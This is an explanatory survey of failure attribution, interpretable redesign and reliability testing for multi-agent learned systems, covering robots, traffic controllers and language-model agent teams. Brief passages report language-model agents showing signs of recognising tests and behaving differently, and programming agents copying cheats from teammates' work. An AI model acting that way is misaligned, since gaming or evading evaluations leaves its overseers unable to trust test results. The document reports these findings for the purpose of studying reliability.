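Chen, Wang and colleagues take delayed effects into account by training a second set of agents to study the first. Their method, EMAI, appears in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024). Each of the original agents keeps its frozen policy and gets a *masking agent*, which decides at every step whether to replace its action with a random one. The masking agents learn to keep the expected return close to its original value:

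minimise |J(π) − J(π with masking)|

J is the expected return. The masking agents also earn a small bonus for every action they replace, since otherwise they could get a perfect result by replacing none. After training, an agent is important at a given moment if its masking agent is unlikely to replace its action.

The researchers tested EMAI on three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two navigation tasks, with 500 episodes per experiment. At every step, they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI rated most important and measured the change in return. They then divided this by the change in return when they randomised the action of an agent picked at random. The ratio was 11% to 118% higher for EMAI than for three other methods. In a battle with 27 soldiers, some of the other methods did no better than picking an agent at random.

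The test favours EMAI because it uses the same random actions as EMAI's training. A more independent test added noise to the chosen agent's observations. In a football counter-attack, the noise lowered the return by 4.45 when EMAI chose the agent, and by 3.16 to 3.45 when the other methods did.

Importance in this sense includes the harm an agent could do. A robot waiting in a corridor recess could rate as very important because a random step might put it in another robot's way, so a high rating does not necessarily mean that a robot is working hard. In a survey of 36 people, 75% found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition than those of the other methods, but the survey did not test whether they understood the difference between importance and effort.

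### Tracing a failure to the first agent

When one agent goes wrong, its teammates soon face unfamiliar situations and may go wrong too. The first agent to show obvious trouble is not necessarily the source, because the source may fail slowly and a later agent dramatically. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method that looks for the source, called Patient-0.

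Stage one checks whether each agent's policy has become unusually sensitive to small changes in its observation *o*. Let a* be the action the policy currently prefers, and let J(o) = −log π(a* | o), which is low when the policy is confident in that action. The method changes the observation slightly, by η, and measures how far J departs from a straight-line prediction:

E = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

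For example, suppose a robot's preferred action is to wait, which it chooses with probability 0.9, so J is 0.105. The gradient predicts that a small change in the robot's sensor readings will raise J to 0.12, but the probability of waiting falls to 0.4 and J rises to 0.916. E is then about 0.8. The method flags an agent when E goes well outside its range in fault-free episodes, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

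Stage two checks whether another agent pushed the suspect into this state. It uses the suspect's critic Qᵢ, which estimates future reward from the state and everyone's actions. The first derivative of −Qᵢ with respect to agent *j*'s action, *g*, measures how much a small change in that action would cost agent *i*. The second derivative, *H*, measures how quickly *g* itself changes. The method combines them:

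D = gᵀ H g

If D is positive, the cost to agent *i* accelerates as agent *j* departs further from its action in the most sensitive direction. The method then adds up agent *j*'s unusual behaviour over the steps before the alarm, counting only those with positive D:

influence of *j* on *i* = Σ w(t) × 1[D > 0] × |Eⱼ(t) − usual Eⱼ|

The weight w(t) is larger for recent steps. The method moves from the suspected agent to the agent with the most influence on it, and repeats from there until it finds no significant influence or returns to an agent it has already visited. In one episode with five agents, the researchers attacked agent 3 from steps 5 to 8. Stage one flagged agent 1 at step 7, and stage two correctly traced the problem to agent 3.

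Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 500 episodes of Simple Spread, in which agents spread out over landmarks, and 100 episodes of a three-against-three battle in StarCraft II. They created each failure by forcing one agent to take harmful actions. The teams were trained with two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO.

| Task and algorithm | Source found by stage one | Wrong suspects corrected by stage two | Source found by both stages |
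|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The final accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is far above the 20% to 33% expected from guessing, but most of it comes from stage one. The test may also be easier than a real investigation, because the attacked agent was the only one taking actions that its own policy had not chosen. Anyone who can calculate the policy's gradients can also calculate how probable each action was, so looking for improbable actions might work nearly as well. Shefin and colleagues did not compare their method with another way of finding the source, because they thought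 earlier detectors addressed different problems.

Their own results also raise doubts about using the critic to measure real influence. They applied the same attack at moments when the derivatives indicated strong, accelerating influence and at other moments. If the derivatives are accurate, attacks at the first set of moments should cause longer instability. They did so in 71% to 82% of comparisons in Simple Spread, but in only 54.5% (MADDPG) and 59.7% (HATRPO) in StarCraft II, where 50% would be chance. HATRPO doesn't train a critic of the required kind, so the researchers had to fit one to recordings afterwards.

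The method requires access to the networks' gradients and assumes that each episode has a single initial fault. It is therefore unsuited to the standoff between two empty robots in the corridor, where both robots are doing exactly what they learned to do and there is no initial fault, or Patient-0, to find.

### Two errors that are harmless alone

Failures with two causes are even harder to attribute. Suppose robot A puts down a shelf so that it juts slightly into the aisle, and a minute later robot B takes the corner too wide. B hits the shelf, and the robots make ten fewer deliveries as a result. Neither error alone would have caused the crash.

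Correcting either error would have prevented the crash and saved ten deliveries, so both errors are causes. If the engineers attribute ten lost deliveries to each error, they count 20 when only ten were lost. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by attributing five to each robot. A made more deliveries that month than any other robot, which is consistent with both calculations because they measure responsibility for one crash rather than average contribution.

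Blame also depends on what the robots were supposed to do. If the warehouse's rules allow shelves to jut out by ten centimetres but forbid wide turns, B is at fault, even though the two errors had identical effects. Experiments on the policies cannot establish who is at fault without these rules. The agent at fault is also not always the best one to fix, since it may be easier to make A place shelves more carefully.

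The order of events can also mislead. Suppose agents A and B each make an error, A first, and the crash would not have happened without both errors. A search for the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the crash picks out A's error, only because A acted first. If either error had been enough to cause the crash, correcting them one at a time would not have prevented it, and the search would have found no cause.

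### Finding the decisive step in a language-model team's log

Developers of language-model teams face these problems whenever a long conversation ends in a wrong answer. Cemri and colleagues' failure categories describe types of failure, while *failure attribution* means finding the agent and the step that caused one. The first dataset for this task, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs in which experts labelled the responsible agent and step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that 126 of these runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles its teams automatically, and 58 from Magentic-One, which has fixed roles.

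Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Its automatically generated runs average 9 steps and its hand-designed ones 29. *AgenTracer* (2025) reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models do much better.

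| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0.0% |

Naming the agent is easier than finding the step, because a run has only a few agents and each may act many times. But a developer who has to rewrite an instruction usually needs to know the step as well. The percentages in the table are based on only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences mean little. For example, Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more long run than Opus 5 did.

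Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of small models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with at most 14.3% for the model's own answers. They conclude that the internal signals contain relevant information that is missing from the model's answers. But the classifier learned from labelled runs, so it may also have learned patterns in the dataset, such as where mistakes usually occur.

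Some of the errors occur because the logs are incomplete. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. They recorded 220 failures with the agents' full inputs. A language-model agent that searched these logs named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy was about 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting it rerun the system to test its hypotheses raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

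*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also assigns responsibility by a different rule. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, the paper labels the checker as responsible, because the team could still have recovered until then. In the warehouse, this rule would blame the crash on a third robot assigned to inspect the aisle. The rule is reasonable for deciding which part of a system to repair, but its labels depend on agents' assigned duties as well as on what caused the failure. A method's accuracy on these labels therefore measures its agreement with the rule as well as its skill at finding causes.

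Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, even when they work from the same instructions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently examined 289 runs differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another might accept its decision to start by writing code. A model that picks a different step from the official label may therefore have given a reasonable answer. The paper proposes ranking steps by how many experts consider them faulty, which gives developers a list of places to look.

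### Labels from reruns

Another way to obtain labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step and inserts one error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures, each known to have been caused by the inserted error. *AgenTracer* also inserts errors into successful runs, and it searches failed runs for a step whose correction leads to success.

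Such labels are better evidence of causation than an expert's reading, but they can be incomplete. For example, robot B might take a corner too wide in a successful run without causing a crash. Inserting A's badly placed shelf into that run would cause one, and only A would be labelled as the cause. A model that identified B's turn would be marked wrong, even though correcting that turn would also have prevented the crash.

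Developers can run the same kind of experiment to investigate their own agents' failures. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier item in a run should restore a saved state, change only that item in what the agent sees, and let the run continue. They also found that restoring a state is more complicated than it seems. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model.

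Five copies restored from the same saved state with the same random seed always matched each other. But they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. The final grades were the same throughout, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem. Developers should therefore rerun a failure unchanged and compare it step by step with the original before crediting a different result to their correction.

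## Turning findings into better designs

Developers who know which step caused a failure still have to decide what to change. A finding counts as a *design insight* if it tells an engineer what to alter in the reward, the sensors, the training conditions or the controller, and if the change then works when someone tests it. Getting there takes three steps:

1. State the finding as a rule that somebody else could program. "The robots coordinate at junctions" is too vague, but "an empty robot pulls aside for a loaded one" is precise enough.
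2. Implement it, either by replacing the policy with the rule or by changing the reward, inputs or training conditions and retraining.
3. Compare the result with the original policy under conditions that played no part in finding the rule. After retraining, engineers should also retrain several policies without the change, because a new random seed alone can alter behaviour.

Researchers often stop before the second step. Mi and colleagues suggest that their analysis of simulated prey can inform the design of swarm controllers, but they did not build one that steers towards the boundary between predators. Their retraining experiment did test a choice of sensors. Prey trained without their neighbours' orientations still herded, so robots could probably do without this information in a similar task.

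### A rule for sharing a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) completed all three steps in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. They studied one learned policy that manages a group of four people, not a team of learned policies.

The people share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out units, and the players choose how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40% on their way back to the pool. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends. The researchers first tried simple managers that follow a formula:

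eᵢ = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ / Σc

Here eᵢ is what player *i* receives, R is the size of the pool, cᵢ is what that player returned in the previous round, and Σc is the total all four players returned. With w = 1, everyone receives the same amount, and the pool usually collapsed. With w = 0, the shares are proportional to what players returned, so a player who returned nothing in one round never received anything again.

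The researchers then trained a neural network to maximise the players' total earnings. With real people, it produced earnings about 150% higher than proportional sharing did, and spread them more evenly. In recordings, the network seemed to share more equally when the pool was fuller. To check this, the researchers gave it false pool sizes in games with simulated players. It shared more generously and more equally as the stated size rose.

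They turned this finding into a rule by making w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)ᵏ

In simulations, earnings were highest with k = 22. At that value, w is only about 0.1 when the pool holds 180 units, so the shares are almost proportional. At 195 units, w is about 0.57, and players who had lost their share receive a substantial amount again.

In games with new groups of people, the rule and the network both produced higher earnings than proportional sharing and did not differ significantly. Earnings were more equal under the rule. Koster and colleagues then retrained the network on a larger set of games and compared it with the rule again, using 80 groups for each. This time the network produced higher earnings, but earnings were still more equal under the rule. The rule is therefore a good design for someone who values equality, but the retrained network is better for someone who cares only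 about total earnings.

Players also found the rule fairer and easier to understand. However, they had read an explanation of how the rule worked, while the explanation of the network gave only its goal. Some of the preference may come from the better explanation.

The rule's success does not mean that the network follows it. The researchers chose k to maximise earnings, not to match the network's decisions. The rule also rewards players for what they returned in the previous round, while the network's offers were most closely related to what players returned after receiving them. The researchers think the network was coaxing players with generous offers. An engineer can use the rule without knowing whether the network follows it, but should not cite it as an explanation of how the network works.

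### Repairing a bridge-maintenance policy

Some findings suggest an obvious fix. For instance, the hiders that escaped from the play area exposed a loophole in the simulator that a designer could close. In other cases, the right fix is less clear.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses the software of the same name to analyse a policy that schedules repairs for three simulated bridges. One policy makes the decisions for all three, so there is only one learner. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Every year for 20 years, the policy chooses between doing nothing (which costs 0 units), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) and replacement (4) for each bridge. Its budget is 10 units every four years. The reward for each year without a failure is 1 − cost/12.

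COOL-MC follows the policy through every situation it can reach and calculates exact probabilities from the model of how bridges deteriorate. The probability that a bridge fails within the 20 years was 3.55% under this policy and would be 0% under the best possible one. Most of the deterioration rates are invented, so these figures don't apply to real bridges.

Gross proposes a loop of training, verifying, explaining and refining. The case study covers the first three stages but includes no retrained policy:

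| Finding | Proposed change | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| The policy does not need precise ratings for bridge 1 | Use three or five condition levels instead of ten | With bridge 1's rating rounded to three levels, the existing policy's failure probability was 3.542% instead of 3.547% |
| The policy does not need to replace bridges | Use major maintenance instead | With this substitution, the existing policy's failure probability stayed at 3.55% |
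| The policy is most sensitive to bridge 1, even when bridge 2 is in the worst condition | Penalise the condition of the worst bridge, or use a network that treats all bridges alike | None |

The first test supports coarser ratings only for bridge 1 under this policy. The third finding is based on gradients, which measure sensitivity rather than harm. Gross also describes the bridges as heterogeneous. If they deteriorate at different rates, some of the unequal sensitivity may be useful, and a network that treats them alike could do worse.

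Gross found a more serious problem by changing the year that the policy received as input. When the policy always received one of the last four years, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the policy cuts maintenance towards the end because failures after year 20 are not penalised. Ending training episodes at random times might fix this. In a later experiment with human players, Koster and colleagues similarly ended each game with probability 0.2 after every round beyond a minimum. To test this on the bridges, an engineer would have to retrain the policy and recalculate the failure probability.

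The policy had only about a one-in-a-million chance of spending its whole budget. Gross interprets this as conservative spending, but the policy may be requesting repairs it cannot afford. When it makes such a request, the simulator instead carries out the first available action on its list, which appears to be doing nothing. The policy's most common choice costs 4 units, and the budget covers it twice with 2 units left over. A third request would bring no maintenance and leave those 2 units unspent. Counting the unaffordable requests would show which explanation is right. If there are many, the engineer could block them during training so that the policy learns to choose among repairs it can afford.

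Any repair also needs tests designed for the new version, like the new attackers trained against each defended version of KataGo.

### Recovering a swarm's rules from its movements

Engineers can also replace a policy with readable rules, as MAVIPER does with decision trees. For swarms, some researchers try to recover the rules from the robots' movements alone.

In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tested this on 20 simulated robots that all followed the same *behaviour tree*, a readable controller that combines simple actions. Each tree contained three actions from a list of nine, such as moving towards neighbours, avoiding collisions or moving at random. An evolutionary algorithm generated candidate trees, simulated them and kept those whose swarms moved most like the original on eight measures,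 including centre, spread and density.

The algorithm recovered 75 of 100 trees exactly, and 43 when each tree had six actions. The original trees were randomly generated, not learned networks, so the right answer was always among the candidates. A neural network might do something that no combination of the nine actions can reproduce. The study also measured how closely the trees matched, not how well the recovered controllers performed a task.

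Many of the failures probably occurred because different trees produced similar movements, not because the search was too short. There are only 165 possible trees with three actions if order does not matter, and the algorithm evaluated 50 candidates in each of 30 generations. It missed random motion in 22 of the 37 trees that contained it, and in 18 of those 22 it chose collision avoidance instead. Alharthi and colleagues point out that collision avoidance can look random when combined with an action that pulls robots together.

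An engineer who installed the wrong tree might not notice a difference until conditions changed. A robot with a collision-avoidance rule has nothing to avoid when it is far from its neighbours, but a robot with a random-motion rule would still wander. Testing the swarm at several densities would help to tell the two rules apart.

Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, derive a new readable policy instead of copying an old one. They first record simulated swarms that follow random policies, and use the recordings to build two models. One is a neural network that estimates the swarm's overall performance from the situations its robots are in. An optimiser searches this network for "desired" situations, meaning those associated with high performance. The other model gives the probability that each action will move a robot from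 one situation to another. The method then looks for the policy with the highest value of

F = (average PageRank of desired situations) / (average PageRank of all situations)

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, here measures how likely a robot is to move into a situation. The result is a table of the probability of each action in each situation. Coppola and colleagues report effective controllers in four case studies of gathering and foraging.

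The table is easy to inspect, but the swarm can fail even when every robot is in its desired situation. In one of the researchers' examples, the robots have to agree on a choice, and each robot's desired situation is to agree with its neighbours. Two groups that are out of contact could settle on different choices, leaving every robot in its desired situation but the swarm divided. They therefore add checks for problems that could keep a swarm from its goal.

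### Controllers on a real highway

Few learned controllers have run outside simulation, and some of those that have are for traffic control. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) designed a cruise controller that saves fuel by smoothing stop-and-go traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They trained it in one car with 24 simulated human drivers behind it, then put copies in several cars.

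The reward penalises very large gaps, because a car could otherwise save energy by staying far behind the car ahead. A separate rule makes the car accelerate when the gap exceeds a limit. Lichtlé and colleagues found that raising this limit saved more energy but usually let fewer cars through. They present this as a trade-off and do not report a redesign based on it. Their results come entirely from simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how learned controllers of this kind reached a field test with 100 vehicles.

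A system of electronic speed-limit signs on the same highway is a better example of analysis changing a design. In *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used learned policies to set limits at 67 locations along 17 miles. Every 30 seconds, each agent picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph based on nearby traffic and the limit chosen by the next agent downstream. All the agents use the same network, which the researchers trained with eight agents in a simulator.

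Before the agents took control in March 2024, the researchers gave them live sensor data without showing drivers the agents' decisions. They refined the algorithm based on what they saw, and repeated the process until its behaviour was satisfactory. The refinements concerned the rules around the network. One rule, a *mask*, stops an agent from choosing a limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream. Safety guards keep limits close to the actual traffic speed, enforce local maximums and remove isolated peaks, such as a 60 between a 30 and a 50. Much of this came from official requirements, so the researchers probably used the trial more to tune the rules than to discover them. Zhang and colleagues leave turning the network itself into readable rules to future work.

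The system's records suggest a further improvement. The researchers report that up to 98% of the policy's decisions were not overridden, but this excludes locations with a maximum speed below 70 mph. With those included, the figures were 81.3% westbound and 87.4% eastbound. Most of the overrides happened because the policy was trained as if every location had the same maximum speed. An engineer could give each agent its local maximum as an input, retrain the network and count the overrides again. The percentages also cover the network and the mask together, so they do not show how often the network alone would break the rules.

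Zhang and colleagues tested a change of sensors while keeping the policy the same. Using recordings from 15 weekday mornings, they replaced the radar readings with more detailed speeds from roadside cameras. The share of slow traffic for which drivers would have received a correct warning rose from 88.6% to 94.0%, and false warnings fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. The older rule-based controller had given correct warnings 74.4% of the time.

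Part of the gain from the cameras may come from how the researchers measured it, since they used the same camera data to set the limits and to check the warnings. When they used radar for both, the policy appeared to give correct warnings 98.0% of the time, almost ten percentage points more than when they checked the radar-based decisions against camera data. Drivers in a recording cannot react to the new limits, so the change still needs a live trial.

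The crash figures cannot yet show whether the learned policy made the road safer. Crashes at times and places with a lowered speed limit fell to 15.8 a month, from 18.4 the year before at times and places where the limit would have been lowered. Other crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, so the total was almost unchanged at about 42, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The reported 26% reduction matches the sum of the 14% fall in the first group and the 12% rise in the second. Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the older controller ran the signs for most of the later year, so even a clear improvement could not be credited to the learned policy alone.

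## What a record of passed tests says about reliability

Engineers can collect much more data by testing a redesign in a simulator than in a highway trial, and they often end up with a long record of passes and no failures. Such a record limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for teams of agents.

### The bound after *n* passes

Suppose a new corridor policy fails each test episode with an unknown probability *p*. If the episodes are independent, the policy passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% confidence level:

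(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

300 passes support the claim that the policy fails less than 1% of the time, and 30,000 passes support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If one episode fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the engineers need about 470 episodes to support the 1% claim.

The 95% means that a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. This no longer holds if engineers test many policies and keep one that passes them all. Among 20 redesigns that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one passes all 300 tests is about 63%. The engineers should therefore test the chosen policy again on new episodes.

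### Estimating a rate

If a policy fails now and then, engineers usually want to estimate how often. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that the observed failure rate p̂ is far from the true one:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). Keeping the error to at most one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence therefore takes about 18,400 episodes, and halving the error takes four times as many. With 50 episodes, the error can be as large as 19 percentage points at the same confidence. Wang and colleagues' attacker won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at ten million visits per move, so its true win rate could have been from 53% to 91%.

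Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate, so its bound is loose when failures are rare. After 18,400 tests without a failure, it shows only that the rate is below about 1%, while the 3/n bound gives 0.016%.

### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

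Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining ones rarely cause failures, so removing each of them helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

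Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free period says about the future. In the simplest version of their model, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours with probability

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

Here *b* is the engineers' confidence before the test, expressed in hours of failure-free running. If they had none, 1,000 hours without a failure give even odds of another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, they need a billion hours of failure-free testing or a very good reason to start with a large *b*.

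Simulated agents can be tested much faster than aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can establish very low failure rates for slow systems, although they consider this unrealistic for real-time control. If a simulator completes one corridor episode per second, three billion passes, enough to support "less than 1 in a billion", would take 95 years on one processor but only three and a half days on 10,000. But the bound would apply only to the simulated corridor. To claim the same rate for the real one, the engineers would need evidence from outside the simulation that the simulator omits no cause of failure that occurs more than once in a billion meetings.

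### Episodes that are not independent

Agents in the same building can be affected by the same problems, so their hours of operation may not be independent tests. Suppose 20 robots work for 15 hours without a failure, and an engineer counts this as 300 robot-hours and claims an hourly failure rate below 1%. If a wet floor or a blocked aisle would have affected all the robots at once, the record is closer to 15 tests than to 300, and 15 passes only support a rate below 18%.

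Repeating an episode in a predictable simulator adds even less. In the StarCraft battles where a fixed timetable could win, a thousand runs from the same starting position would repeat almost the same test. Agents that keep memories or shared files between episodes cause a different problem, because one bad episode can make the next more likely to fail. Vaid's programming agents, for instance, copied cheats from work their teammates had submitted in earlier rounds.

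Dependence also makes one robot less useful as a backup for another. If each of two robots misses an obstacle 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If both run the same network and get nearly the same view, they may both miss it once in 100. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even separately written programs tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them.

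### Test conditions that differ from use

The 3/n bound applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. In one task, two robots that shared a network had to swap ends of a corridor. They passed all ten simulated runs, which supports a failure rate below 26%, but failed five of ten runs on real robots with noisy sensors. If the true failure rate had been the same in both settings, such different results would have been very unlikely.

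In the warehouse, a thousand recorded meetings without a standoff are evidence that the standoff rate is below 0.3%. But if the robots yield to loaded robots, half of all meetings end in a standoff after the second dock opens. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

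Engineers can at least account for situations they know they haven't tested. If these make up a share *u* of real use, and the policy has passed *n* tests drawn from the rest, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − u) × 3/n + u

With *u* at 2%, even 30,000 passes support only "below about 2%", because the policy might fail every time in the untested situations.

Matching tests to real use is harder for a policy than for an image classifier, because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that small errors can therefore build up over a long episode, even if each decision looks robust. They conclude that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures and that safety-critical policies also need mathematical verification. In a team, errors can also spread from one robot to the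 others.

An agent built on a language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

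### Repairs, updates and new partners

Retraining a policy to fix a fault produces a new policy with no test record, so an engineer who fixes a fault found in test 29,000 can't count the earlier tests towards the new policy's total. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run without failures. Retraining a neural network is riskier than changing a few lines of code, because it can alter the response to every input.

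Changing the tested policy's partners has the same effect, even if the policy itself stays the same, and the number of possible teams grows quickly. If each of ten robots can run any of three software versions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign them. If the robots are otherwise interchangeable, only the number running each version matters, which leaves 66 teams. Showing that one team fails less than 1% of the time takes 300 passes. Showing this for all 66, with 95% confidence in the whole set of claims, takes about 720 passes per team, or more than 47,000 in total.

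If the engineers know how often each team will occur, they can run fewer tests by drawing teams at random in those proportions. 300 passes then support an average failure rate below 1%, no matter how many combinations there are. The average could still be below 1% if one team always fails, as long as that team makes up less than 1% of use. The result also doesn't apply to an opponent trained to beat the policy.

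### Directed search with reweighting

Random testing wastes most of its episodes on easy situations. Handpicked probes find faults faster, but, as with the unit tests in Overcooked, their results don't measure how often a policy fails in ordinary use. So passing 300 of them doesn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because the analyst may have overlooked a common problem.

*Importance sampling* makes it possible to concentrate on difficult situations and still estimate the rate in ordinary use. The tester draws each starting situation *x* from a distribution q(x) that favours difficult cases, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

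p̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

Here p(x) is how often the situation occurs in use, and c(x) is 1 if the policy fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose two empty robots meet in 1% of real cases and get stuck half the time, while all other meetings go well. The true failure rate is then 0.5%, and there is a 61% chance that 100 random tests would include no failures. If half of the 100 tests are instead meetings between empty robots, about 25 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 25 × 0.02/100, or 0.5%, which matches the true rate.

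In practice, nobody knows in advance which situations are difficult. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict failures from the starting situation. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the researchers trained the network on failures from earlier in training, when the agents were worse. They then sampled situations in proportion to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted probability of failure. If the predictions are accurate, sampling this way gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate.

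They tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing:

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, directed search | 750 | 15,000 |

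The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The humanoid had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and random testing for the same number would still have had about a 7% chance of missing every failure. When the researchers compared 50 saved versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random testing, so they had no basis for choosing among those 36. Using directed search, they chose a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random testing.

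Bad predictions do not bias the estimate, provided that every situation in which the policy can fail has some chance of selection. But if the predictor gives a dangerous situation a very small chance of selection, most test campaigns will miss it, and their estimated failure rates will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones, and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the work of random testing alone.

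The method also assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues tested the method only on single agents, and the assumption may be less true for teams. Two half-trained robots may collide because they have not learned to yield, but after training they may get stuck waiting for each other. In hide-and-seek, seekers learned new strategies late in training, so hiders' early failures would have been poor predictors of box surfing.

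The more recent search by Gross and colleagues covers teams, but it discards starting situations in which the agents' predictions roughly agree, and reweighting cannot correct for situations that are never tested. Engineers could adapt the method by running a random share of the discarded tests and giving any failures among them more weight to account for the discarded tests that were not run.

### What assurance guidance asks for

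According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

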